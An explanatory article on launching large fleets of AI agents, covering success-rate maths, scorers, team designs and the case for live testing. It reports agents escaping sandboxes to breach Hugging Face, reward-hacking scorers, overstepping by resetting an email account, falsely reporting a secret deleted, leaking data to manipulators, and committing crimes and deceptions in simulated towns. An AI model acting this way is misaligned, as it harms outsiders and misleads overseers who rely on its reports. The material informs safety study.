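# Running large numbers of AI agents in parallel, and the risks of releasing them into live environments

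## What it means to launch many agents at once

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that takes many steps on its own towards a goal. The same agent with the same instructions can do well on one attempt and badly on the next. AI developers use this variation by launching hundreds or thousands of attempts at once, sometimes tens of thousands. They expect most to fail and keep the few that succeed. Large batches turn up proofs, software flaws and faster programs that a single attempt would usually miss. In 2026, large batches also harmed companies and people who had no part in the work. Developers and their critics disagree about how far the practice should go.

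An agent is a fairly simple program. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, describes it as a loop. The program sends the language model a prompt with the goal and the steps so far, asks for the next action, carries it out, and starts again with a longer prompt. Developers call the program around the model a harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent always measures the harness and the model together.

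### One program, a hundred attempts

Suppose a developer wants to make a slow program faster. She gives 100 agents the same instruction, lets each work alone, and keeps the fastest version that still produces correct output. One agent's attempt, from launch to stop, is a run. All the runs she launched together are a fleet, whether or not she wants them to communicate. The scorer is whatever determines which versions are correct and how fast they are. Here it is a small program that compares outputs and times each version, but in other cases it is a second AI model or a person.

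Each agent works inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment that should limit what the agent can reach. If an agent deletes the wrong files, it damages only its own copy. A live environment, by contrast, consists of real systems that other people use, such as the open internet, public websites or a company's servers. Agents can work on speeding up a program without a live environment, because the code, the test data and the timer all fit in the sandbox.

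In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave about 100 agents, all using the same mid-sized model, 12 hours each to speed up an image-recognition network on a single graphics chip. The scorer checked every version against the original on seven kinds of input and timed the two side by side. A version that crashed or gave wrong output scored zero. The average run made the network 3.58 times as fast. The best of ten runs reached 5.65 times on average, the best of 50 reached 6.20 and the best of 100 reached 6.29. A developer who keeps only the best run therefore gets a much larger speedup than a typical run would give, but going from 50 agents to 100 adds very little.

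Wang and colleagues calculated these "best of" figures by taking every possible subset of a given size from their pool of runs, finding the best score in each subset and averaging those scores. Averaging matters because a single fleet's high score could be luck. If five runs score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, the expected best of one is their average, 5.4. The expected best of two is 7.1, and the best of all five is 9.

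Many tasks have no speed to measure and simply succeed or fail. For these, Anthropic uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. If an agent fails a task 99 times in 100, a fleet of 100 has about a 63% chance of at least one success, so a developer looking for one good program can expect nearly every run to fail and still launch them. A companion figure, pass^k, is the chance that all *k* runs succeed, and it falls as the fleet grows. The same arithmetic applies to conduct. If each run has a 99% chance of staying within its limits, there is only about a 37% chance that all 100 will. Pass^k is therefore the more relevant figure for anyone whom a single stray run could hurt.

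This method depends on the scorer, which can check what an agent wrote or what it changed. These can differ, since an agent may report that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. Programs score quickly and cheaply but can reject a good answer in an unexpected form. AI models can score open-ended work, but their scores vary. People are the most reliable scorers and the slowest, so in practice software does most of the scoring for a large fleet. Agents sometimes get a good score without doing the task as the developer intended, which researchers call reward hacking. On two of their other tasks, Wang and colleagues discarded runs in which the agent had found a known way to fool the scorer.

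### Independent runs, rounds and teams

The hundred agents in the example are independent. No run learns anything from another, and an extra run can never lower the best score.

A developer can also work in rounds. After an hour she scores all 100 versions, discards the slowest 90, starts ten new runs from each of the ten survivors, and repeats. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes such a procedure for coding agents. It takes a few leading unfinished runs and continues each in several ways for a fixed number of steps. A language model then writes scoring criteria for the task and applies them to both the old runs and their continuations, with extra criteria to break ties. The highest-scoring runs go into the next round. Because later runs start from earlier winners, a fault that the scorer misses in the first round can end up in every run of the final round.

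The agents can instead divide the work as a team. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. Each agent claimed a job by writing a small text file in a shared folder, so that the others would pick something else, and merged its finished code into the common project. In two weeks, for just under $20,000, the agents produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the core of the Linux operating system. Dividing the work was harder than adding agents, however. When only one big task remained, all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, until Carlini found a way to split up the task.

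Wang and colleagues also combined these arrangements by running several teams of ten agents and keeping the best team's result. The agents had no assigned roles and posted their findings to a forum. On the image-recognition network, ten such teams reached 8.33 times the original speed, compared with 6.29 times for the same number of agents working alone. Putting a manager in charge made the teams worse on all three tasks for which the paper compares the two. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reports the opposite from a project at the software company Cursor, in which hundreds of agents built a web browser. Agents of equal rank avoided the hard parts until planners handed out the work. The jobs were very different, and neither result shows how a team should be run in general.

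A team needs a shared channel, which is any place where separate runs can leave information for one another. Carlini's folder and the forum were both examples. Independent runs are supposed to have no shared channel, but a developer can create one by accident whenever many runs use the same storage or server.

### From a few agents to hundreds of thousands

Everyday coding tools such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code run agents in parallel on a small scale, letting one agent hand parts of a job to a few helpers, or subagents. Newport sees this mostly as a way to manage prompts, since each helper starts with a short, clean one. The benefit is modest on ordinary work. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) found that an agent with subagents passed roughly 1 to 5 percentage points more of the hidden tests than an agent working alone, and cost as much as 3.8 times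 more to run. The gain was larger on hard tasks and smaller with a newer model that checked more of its own work.

Some teams are much larger. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. But the largest fleets run during training and testing, where developers may not think of them as fleets.

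Developers use reinforcement learning to train models to act as agents. The current model attempts many tasks in sandboxes, a scorer grades each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make well-scored behaviour more likely. Then the cycle repeats. This is similar to working in rounds, except that each cycle passes on a changed model instead of a copy of the best run. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes one such training system, which gives every attempt a fresh sandbox and automatically checks what the agent leaves behind. Its developers had to add defences after agents found shortcuts that exposed grading information.

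*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one unit of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's platform opens about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day, with about 380,000 in use at peak, and that a single job can request up to 32,000. *Sandman* (2026) reports that 122 training jobs for coding agents at Amazon used 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks, an average of about 25,000 each. Sandbox counts are only a rough guide to the number of agents, since DeepSeek's figure also includes short tasks such as running a single script.

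Capability tests use much the same machinery, but their scores measure the model without changing it. Testers repeat each task because a single attempt is little evidence of how often an agent succeeds, so a test with many tasks can require a large number of agents. On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began a set of cybersecurity tests that launched tens of thousands of agents (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI intended the agents to be fully isolated from one another. Some of them got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In its later report on the breach, OpenAI described the tests as "routine testing".

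### Agents outside the laboratories

Members of the public were launching agents too. In February 2026, Axios' *The bot population bomb* compared the growth in agent numbers to the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms some 500 million years ago, and traced the excitement about agents to three projects. Gas Town, by the programmer Steve Yegge, organised dozens of coding agents to do work and monitor one another. OpenClaw was a free agent that people ran on their own computers. Moltbook was a discussion forum for agents only. Tens of thousands of agents were using it by February 2, according to Axios' *AI+* (2026).

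Axios also reported that bots' share of web traffic had grown rapidly in 2025, and quoted the investor and engineer Rohit Krishnan, who thought that serious use of agents would lead to "a trillion agents very quickly". That is a guess, and the article gives no count of agents to compare it with. Its description of the boom as a "massive uncontrolled experiment" is more convincing. The agents on Moltbook were not a fleet in the sense used above, because many people had launched them for their own purposes. No single developer had chosen the task or the scorer, or could stop all the agents.

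### Degrees of live access

The harm a run can do to the outside world depends heavily on how much of that world it can reach. A run with no live access can access only what the developer has put in its sandbox and any private storage attached to it. The agents in Carlini's compiler project worked this way and never had internet access.

Other runs may read from live systems but should not change them. Research agents are the common case. Andrew Ng's *Agents Running in Parallel Get There Faster* describes agents that fetch many web pages at the same time and combine what they find in a report. Read access can also be limited to certain sources. On DeepSeek's platform, for example, a developer can let a sandbox download from one public library of software components and block another. A "sandboxed" run may therefore still reach live systems, and the label doesn't specify which. Even reading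 isn't entirely harmless, because a large fleet sends a great many requests to other people's servers.

The widest access lets an agent write or act, such as by posting a message, buying a ticket or changing a file on someone else's machine. *Into the mist* (Clark, 2026) describes OpenClaw as software that gives an agent access to everything on its user's computer. The 100 agents in the example would have the widest access if the developer let each of them publish its faster program to a public website. Their mistakes would then affect outsiders, the people and organisations affected by a run they neither launched nor agreed to, and deleting the sandbox would not undo those mistakes.

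### Three positions

Some people favor launching many agents and keeping the best results, and Ng expects the number that can usefully work in parallel to be "very high". Others want to test agents in real conditions because they think a sandbox leaves out most of what a finished product will encounter. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) acknowledges that developers know very little about how agents behave in complex real-world settings with many other agents. A third group opposes both approaches on the principle that nobody should experiment on outsiders. Newport wants AI companies to stop running agent loops unsupervised with powerful tools, and he considers any damage the loops cause to be the companies' fault.

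## The case for launching many agents and keeping the few that succeed

The argument for running large fleets of agents is that one success can outweigh the losses from hundreds of failures. A run that gets nowhere in a sandbox uses some computing time before the developer deletes it, so the loss is small and fairly predictable. A successful run leaves behind a proof, a faster program or a report of a security flaw that nobody has to find again.

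OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, gives an idea of what successful attempts cost. An internal version of Astra, then the company's next major model, found new results on ten open problems in fields as far apart as group theory and lattice cryptography. Developers pay for language models by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. The tokens needed to find the ten solutions would have cost roughly $2,000, or $200 each. The whole search presumably cost more. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but OpenAI did not disclose how many.

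Supporters also argue for launching many runs because nobody knows beforehand which approach will work. Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, expects every leading AI company to set swarms of agents to work on small models and apply the most promising ideas to larger ones. According to Kahn (2026) in *The Karpathy Loop*, he wants such a swarm to resemble "a research community" more than a single doctoral student. Human research already works a little like this. Many groups try different approaches, most fail, and everybody uses the result that holds up.

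This argument depends on failed runs using only some of their owner's computing time and harming nobody else, which is much easier to ensure in a sandbox than in a live environment.

### The chance of at least one success

The formula for pass@k follows from the chance that every run fails. If each of *N* independent runs succeeds with probability *p*, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. In every other case at least one run succeeds, so:

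chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

With *p* = 1% and *N* = 300, the chance that all the runs fail is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. The developer therefore has about a 95% chance of at least one success from an agent that nearly always fails. In general, she needs roughly 3/*p* runs for a 95% chance, which means 300 at *p* = 1% and 3,000 at *p* = 0.1%. For a 99% chance, she needs about 4.6/*p*.

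She could save money by launching the runs one after another and stopping at the first success. With *p* = 1% and a limit of 300, she would use about 95 runs on average and have the same 95% chance of succeeding. But if each run takes 12 hours, 95 runs in sequence take nearly seven weeks. Launching all 300 at once uses about 205 more runs on average but takes only half a day.

Even with very cheap runs, a fleet has a sensible maximum size. An extra run only matters if all the others fail, so adding one to a fleet of *N* raises the chance of success by *p*(1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. If each run has a 1% chance of success (*p* = 1%), the first run adds a full percentage point and the 301st adds about a twentieth of a point. If a success is worth $100,000 and a run costs $100, adding runs pays until the fleet reaches about 230. If the success were worth $10 million, a hundred times as much, the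 best fleet would be only three times as large, at about 690 runs.

### When some tasks are impossible

So far *p* has been the same for every task. A developer usually knows only the average success rate across a set of tasks, and putting that average into the formula can mislead her badly.

Suppose that half the tasks are impossible for her agent and that each run on the other half succeeds 2% of the time. The average success rate is still 1%. With 300 runs per task, she solves 99.8% of the possible tasks and none of the impossible ones, or about 50% of all tasks.

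| Runs per task | Tasks solved if every task has *p* = 1% | Tasks solved if half have *p* = 2% and half are impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 300 | 95% | 50% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

At ten runs per task the two cases look almost the same, so a small trial would not reveal the problem. By 300 runs nearly every solvable task has been solved, and any further runs go to tasks that no run can solve. A milder form of this problem occurs whenever tasks differ in difficulty. At 300 runs, raising a task's *p* from 1% to 2% increases its chance of being solved by only five percentage points, while lowering *p* from 1% to zero reduces that chance by 95 points.

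"Impossible" here means impossible for this agent as the developer has set it up. The model may lack a necessary idea, or the sandbox may lack a tool. A better model or a different prompt could make the task solvable, but more copies of the same agent could not. The developer also can't easily tell which tasks to give up on. If 300 runs all fail, *p* is probably below 1%, but it could be zero or one in a thousand. If it is one in a thousand, at least one of the next few thousand runs would probably succeed.

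### Variety between runs

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, but copies of one model are only partly independent. A language model chooses its words with some randomness, so two agents with the same prompt will write different text, but they may still settle on the same plan and fail for the same reason. Suppose that 300 runs use only ten approaches, that each approach has a 1% chance of working, and that all the runs sharing an approach succeed or fail together. The 300 runs then amount to ten attempts, and the developer's chance of at least one success is under 10%.

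Anthropic has seen much of this sameness. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branches of a software project the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another, researchers asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, and more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws scenes by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another. Anthropic expects more variety among agents outside the laboratory, because they will have different histories and run on different models.

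Developers can create variety on purpose, for instance by giving runs different instructions, tools or starting points. In Anthropic's research system, each helper agent has its own prompt and follows its own line of search. This reduces what the company calls path dependency, where an early choice limits everything after it.

Trying different methods can raise the chance that at least one run succeeds, even when it makes the average run worse. Suppose that method A has a 60% chance of being right for a task, method B independently has a 30% chance, and any reasonable number of runs is enough to find out whether a method is right. If a developer uses A for all 300 runs, her chance of success is 60%. If she gives each method 150 runs, she fails only when both methods are wrong, which has a 28% chance (0.4 × 0.7). Her chance of success rises to 72%, although the expected share of successful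 runs drops from 60% to 45%.

### A cheap and reliable scorer

Launching many agents is useful only if the developer can find the successes among the failures. If an expert needs half an hour to check each run, 300 runs take 150 hours to check, nearly all of it spent on failures. Relying on expert checks therefore undermines the assumption that failed runs use few resources.

The scorer's accuracy matters even more. At *p* = 1%, a fleet of 300 contains about three real successes and 297 failures. If the scorer wrongly accepts one failure in a hundred, it passes about three bad runs, so an accepted run is as likely to be bad as good. At *p* = 0.1%, the same scorer accepts about ten bad runs for every good one. The rarer the successes, the stricter the scorer has to be, even if no agent tries to cheat. Wrongly rejecting good runs does less damage. At *p* = 1%, a scorer that rejects one good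 run in three still leaves the developer with about two successes.

Mathematics suits the method because a program can check, line by line, a proof written in Lean, a language for formal proofs. A person still has to confirm that the theorem in the Lean file is the one mathematicians asked about, but that can be quick. In one major proof from October 2026, the formal statement is nine lines long and relies on a standard definition.

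Karpathy thinks that a swarm can work on "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate". Kahn quotes him as adding that the metric can also have a more efficient proxy, such as training a smaller model. His claim doesn't require the metric to be accurate, and it excludes the many goals that nobody knows how to measure efficiently. Anthropic asked teams of up to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. It tried several ways of organising the teams, but all of them produced bad games, with baffling interfaces and a pace too fast or slow for human players. Anthropic attributed this to the models' poor taste. Beyond checking that a game runs, a program can't easily test whether anyone would want to play it.

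### From AlphaCode to Fleet of Agents

Generating many answers and keeping a few is older than today's agents. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) describes a DeepMind system that wrote up to a million short programs for a single contest problem. To make the programs differ, the researchers had it write half in Python and half in C++ and varied the hints in its prompt. The system ran each program on the worked examples in the problem statement and discarded the roughly 99% that failed. It grouped the rest by how they behaved on other inputs and submitted at most ten. It ranked near the middle of the human contestants.

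In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) studied how the number of attempts affects success. An openly available model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs with one attempt per bug. With 250 attempts per bug, at least one attempt succeeded on 56% of the bugs, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time.

Those figures also show the limit described above. If every bug had been equally hard, with a 15.9% chance per attempt, about 26 attempts would have fixed 99% of them. But 250 attempts left 44% unfixed, so the bugs must have varied widely in difficulty. The study also found that results depended heavily on the scorer. On school and competition mathematics, 10,000 attempts per problem produced at least one correct answer for more than 95% of problems. But when the researchers had no automatic check and chose answers by majority vote or with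 a second model, the results stopped improving after a few hundred attempts, because these methods missed correct answers that were among the attempts.

In both of these methods, a run that starts badly carries on to the end. *Fleet of Agents* (Arora, Klein and colleagues, 2024) moves effort to the promising runs while the search is still going. Each agent works alone for a set number of steps. A value function then estimates how promising each unfinished attempt is, and the software draws a new fleet of the same size from those attempts. It is more likely to draw better attempts, and it can draw the same one several times. If five agents have values of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and the chances are proportional to the values, the best attempt fills three of the five places on average. The researchers instead used an exponential rule, with a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours better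 attempts. If no attempt is clearly ahead, the fleet keeps most of its variety. An agent that reaches a dead end immediately becomes a copy of another.

Arora and colleagues tried this on the Game of 24, a puzzle where the player uses ordinary arithmetic to make 24 from four given numbers. They compared their method, Fleet of Agents, with Tree of Thoughts, an earlier method that extends a fixed number of the best partial solutions at each step. On 100 puzzles, with the same underlying model, Fleet of Agents solved 26.3% for $1.79 and Tree of Thoughts solved 13.6% for $1.71. A cheaper version of Fleet of Agents solved 15.4% for $1.04.

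The puzzles are small and the model is old, so the percentages are weak evidence about agents in 2026. The design is still relevant, and the rounds in *Before the Rollout Ends* follow much the same pattern. The design depends on the scorer both to recognise a finished solution and to judge unfinished work. Arora and colleagues also let the fleet return to an earlier point in the search when the current attempts look poor. They note that this is possible because many tasks are simulated, and that some steps elsewhere cannot be reversed.

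### Four thousand mathematics problems

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released the largest set of results yet from this kind of search. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, with results on 372 of the problems, or about 9%. The model produced nothing publishable on the rest.

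*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) breaks down the results. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) as fully solved and reported special cases for another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, which a search might find by luck. The rest were mostly general proofs.

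The release also shows how one success can lead to others. One paper proved that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8, and four other papers in the release cite it. Another paper in the release settled whether any algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions, and its proof depends on two of the release's other results. Supporters have this benefit in mind when they say a success is permanent. But when results build on each other, it also matters more that each one is right.

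Most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. *N* was therefore close to 1 for most problems, and the fleet was large because the list of problems was long. OpenAI did not have to guess which problems the model could solve, since it could try them all. But the release offers little evidence of what 300 attempts at each problem would have achieved. The model might solve some of the roughly 3,600 unsolved problems on a second attempt, and it might be unable to solve others however many times it tried.

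OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of this at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI did not say whether failed attempts cost the same, but if they did, all 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million in total, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem with a result. That is nearly eleven times the cost of a successful attempt alone, but still less than most research grants.

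A month earlier, OpenAI had concentrated its effort on one problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, which settled a question that had been open for about 90 years. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the effort used 10,000 agents over 88 hours, or 880,000 agent-hours if every agent worked throughout. Leech and colleagues point out that the average budget in October was far too small for anything similar. They suspect that the zeta-function result was an exception, because OpenAI said it did not come from the standard procedure. Making a small attempt at every problem and a very large one at a few famous problems is a reasonable way to divide a budget, and OpenAI seems to have done roughly that.

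The success rate depends heavily on which problems go on the list. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with a 45% rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement. eWeek reports that after the ten results in August, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said a publicly available Claude model had reproduced about half of them within 24 hours from a generic prompt. But an AI model had already solved all ten problems, so Alpöge's list had none of the impossible tasks that take up most of the effort in a real search.

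### Seven hundred experiments and a web browser

Karpathy's own experiment, in March 2026, was much smaller. He gave one agent 630 lines of code for training a small language model and let it run for two days. The agent repeatedly changed the code, trained the model briefly and measured the result. It carried out 700 experiments, about one every four minutes, and found 20 changes that helped, a failure rate of 97%. Some of 700 attempts will look good by chance, but training also sped up by 11% when Karpathy applied the 20 changes to a larger model, which is more convincing evidence. Tobias Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, ran the same software overnight on a model of his own and reported a 19% improvement from 37 experiments.

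Karpathy used a single agent on a single path, though people sometimes cite his work as a success for swarms. Each experiment could build on the ones before it, which independent runs cannot do. He sees parallel agents as the next step. Critics said that companies had been automating such experiments for years under the name AutoML. Karpathy answered that the older systems he knew were far weaker, because they had no language model that could write arbitrary code and learn from earlier attempts. Neither side disputes that most attempts fail, or that a quick, objective measurement makes the failures tolerable.

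Cursor's browser project divided the work among thousands of agents. *Towards self-driving codebases* (Lin) describes a week-long run in which the system made up to about 1,000 code changes per hour and ten million tool calls, with no human intervention after the start. Most runs peaked at several hundred agents at once. The formula for at least one success does not apply here, because the browser needs thousands of jobs to go right and a single success is almost useless. The argument for using many agents here is that a failed job does little harm when another agent can pick it up.

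Lin had to learn how to keep failures from doing much harm. In an early version, the agents coordinated through one shared file that only one agent could change at a time, and 20 agents got about as much done as one to three. Later he required every change to be free of errors before an agent could submit it. A single typing mistake could then halt the whole system, because many agents tried to fix it and got in one another's way. Lin had more success when he allowed a small, steady number of errors and relied on other agents to fix them. He recommends a final clean-up before release.

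Running hundreds of agents did not protect the project from bad instructions, because they all received the same ones and none was going to correct them. When Lin vaguely asked them to implement the technical standards for browsers, they worked in depth on features that hardly anyone uses. The first version's design could not be extended into a complete browser, and Lin blames his original specification.

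### Two hundred and sixty-six flaws against twenty-one

Anthropic compared independent and coordinating agents in a search for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. In the coordinated version, 45 agents received identical instructions, their own virtual machines and a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. In the independent version, each agent worked alone on an assigned part of the code. Using the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 flaws and the independent ones found 21.

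Coordination accounts for only part of the ratio of nearly 13 to 1, because the coordinating agents also used more tokens (27 million, against 6.5 million for the independent ones). At the rate they were finding flaws, the independent agents would have found about 87 with 27 million tokens, if they had not run out of new ones. That adjustment alone reduces the ratio to about 3 to 1.

The two groups also searched different code. The independent agents were told to search the core directories of each project, while the coordinating agents could search wherever they expected to find flaws most easily. About half of the 266 flaws the coordinating agents found were outside the core. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems interact, reproduces Anthropic's chart and points out the line that counts only flaws in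 the code both groups searched. By that count, the coordinating agents found roughly 133 flaws, or one for every 200,000 tokens they used, including tokens used outside the core. The independent agents found one for every 310,000 tokens. Anthropic calls the two rates comparable.

Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, which led Anthropic to describe the methods as largely complementary, but the coordinated search contributed far more. The coordinating agents found 254 flaws that the independent agents missed, and they missed only nine of the independent agents' 21. A developer who had already run the coordinated search would have gained just those nine by adding the independent one.

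The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many flaws remained. If the coordinating agents found 12 out of every 21 flaws in the core code, the 133 they found there imply a total of about 230, so they missed nearly 100. The real total is probably higher, because both methods are likely to find the easy flaws first. The coordinating agents were still finding new flaws at a steady rate when the experiment ended, so the figure of 266 depends partly on when Anthropic stopped it.

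The choice of model also made a large difference. A coordinating team running on another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, found only 41 flaws. Still, the Mythos Preview agents did things that isolated agents could not, such as specialising in particular kinds of flaw while following one another's findings on the forum. Anthropic predicts that such coordination will eventually beat uncoordinated search. Testing that would require giving both groups the same code, number of tokens and judge.

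## The case for testing agents by mass release

A developer can learn how capable her agent is by having it search for proofs and software flaws. Before she sells it, she also needs to know how badly it can go wrong among people and programs she didn't choose. One way to find out is mass release, which means releasing a product to a very large number of users or into a very large number of settings at once and watching what fails.

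In *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild*, Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues (2023) made an early case for testing agents on the open internet. They argued that agents cannot be used safely there until they have been safely tested there, and compared such tests with clinical trials and with the step from wind tunnel to flight. They also argued that live tests need their own safety limits, and that developers should not simply launch agents and see what happens.

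### What short, clean tests miss

Most tests of agents resemble exams, according to *Emergence World*, an essay by the AI start-up Emergence AI. The agent gets a separate task in a clean environment and a score within minutes or hours. A pass is evidence that the agent can do that task once, but poor evidence of how it will behave over weeks of work. An agent that runs that long keeps notes and acts on them later, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. Researchers use the term drift for this kind of gradual change in an agent's behavior.

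On the open internet, an agent also meets people who lie about who they are, web pages with instructions planted for it to read, and other companies' agents. A clean environment has none of these unless a developer imitates them, and she can imitate only the ones she has thought of.

Other failures are rare. If something goes wrong in one run out of 10,000, a test of 100 runs has about a 1% chance of catching it. A product that starts a million runs a day would produce about 100 such failures daily.

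### Three thousand clean runs

If a developer launches 3,000 independent runs and none of them does any harm, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than one in 1,000. At that rate, the chance that all 3,000 runs would be harmless is 0.999<sup>3,000</sup>, or about 5%, and at any higher rate the chance is smaller.

If none of *n* runs is harmful, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of harmful runs, *p*, is about 3/*n*. This comes from solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The same calculation shows that about 3/*p* runs give a 95% chance of at least one success when *p* is the success rate.

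| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in 100,000 later runs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |

Doctors call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. They said it holds for more than 30 patients.

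Drug researchers also use the rule to plan studies. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of a painkiller in 1,250 patients. If none of them developed liver problems, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 patients to have liver problems even without the drug, so they added comparison groups. Live tests of agents have the same difficulty. Public websites receive spam and lose pages even when no agents are being tested, and a developer needs to know how much of this would have happened without the test.

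The rule of three is a good argument for large releases. To rule out failures more common than one in 100,000, a developer needs 300,000 clean runs. DeepSeek's platform opens millions of sandboxes a day, so launching that many is no longer hard. Making the runs realistic and varied is much harder, but a release to real users provides such runs without the developer having to design them.

But doing many runs doesn't make up for keeping each one short. *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* warns readers to consider both the size and the duration of a trial that found no significant harm. Likewise, three thousand hour-long runs without a problem give no information about what an agent does in its second week.

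### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes an experiment that gave six agents real tools for two weeks in February 2026. The agents ran on OpenClaw, four with the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two with Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account, access to a chat server and unrestricted use of a command line. Each also had an owner, who had set it up and whose instructions it was supposed to follow. Twenty AI researchers then talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

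Many of the successful attacks needed little technical skill. One researcher complained to an agent about a lost email, said time was running out and asked for a list of recent messages. The agent sent him records of 124 emails, mostly unrelated to him. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number, but forwarded the entire email containing it when a researcher asked for the email instead. In a third case, an agent recognised an impostor in one chat channel but was deceived in another, where it had no record of the first conversation. It then deleted its own memory files on the impostor's instructions.

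The agents could also do damage while trying to help. A researcher told one of them a secret by email and pressed it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it offered to reset its email account, asked for confirmation and went ahead. This wiped its local email program but left the message on the provider's server. The agent reported that the secret was gone, and its owner had to reinstall everything by hand.

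Other attacks failed. One agent refused to forge an email's sender, however the researcher presented the request. Another resisted more than 14 variations of a trick that used fake signs of authority. One agent, Doug, warned another, Mira, that the same researcher seemed to be probing them both, and Mira agreed to stop cooperating. The researchers found no lasting record of this decision in Mira's memory files, so Mira might well have complied the next time.

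A test with one user and one task would have missed most of these failures, because they depended on strangers, owners and several channels of communication. But the study gives no failure rate, because Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples and did not record every unsuccessful attack. They also ignored OpenClaw's advice against letting untrusted people talk to an agent. Humans started most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely used the features that let them work unprompted, so the study is weak evidence about what agents do when left alone.

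The study is also awkward for supporters of mass release, because it used only six agents. Twenty people who were trying to cause trouble found at least ten significant security breaches in two weeks. A developer who worries about manipulation may learn more from a few determined attackers than from 100,000 ordinary users. The case for mass release is stronger for finding accidents too rare for a small group to come across.

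### Five simulated towns

Drift takes time to appear, even in a small group. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) followed five simulated towns for 15 days. Each began with ten agents, who had roles such as engineer or conflict mediator and more than 120 tools. The rules forbade violence, theft and arson, but the agents had tools for all three. They had to earn energy to stay alive, and they could pass laws with 70% of the vote. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four models.

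| Model | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture | 237 or 352 | 3 | 12 |

The crime figures come from Emergence AI's essay, which gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, while the paper's breakdown by agent gives 237. The Grok town died out within about four days. In the GPT-5-mini town, the agents committed almost no crimes but failed to earn enough energy, and all died within a week. A one-hour test would have missed both collapses.

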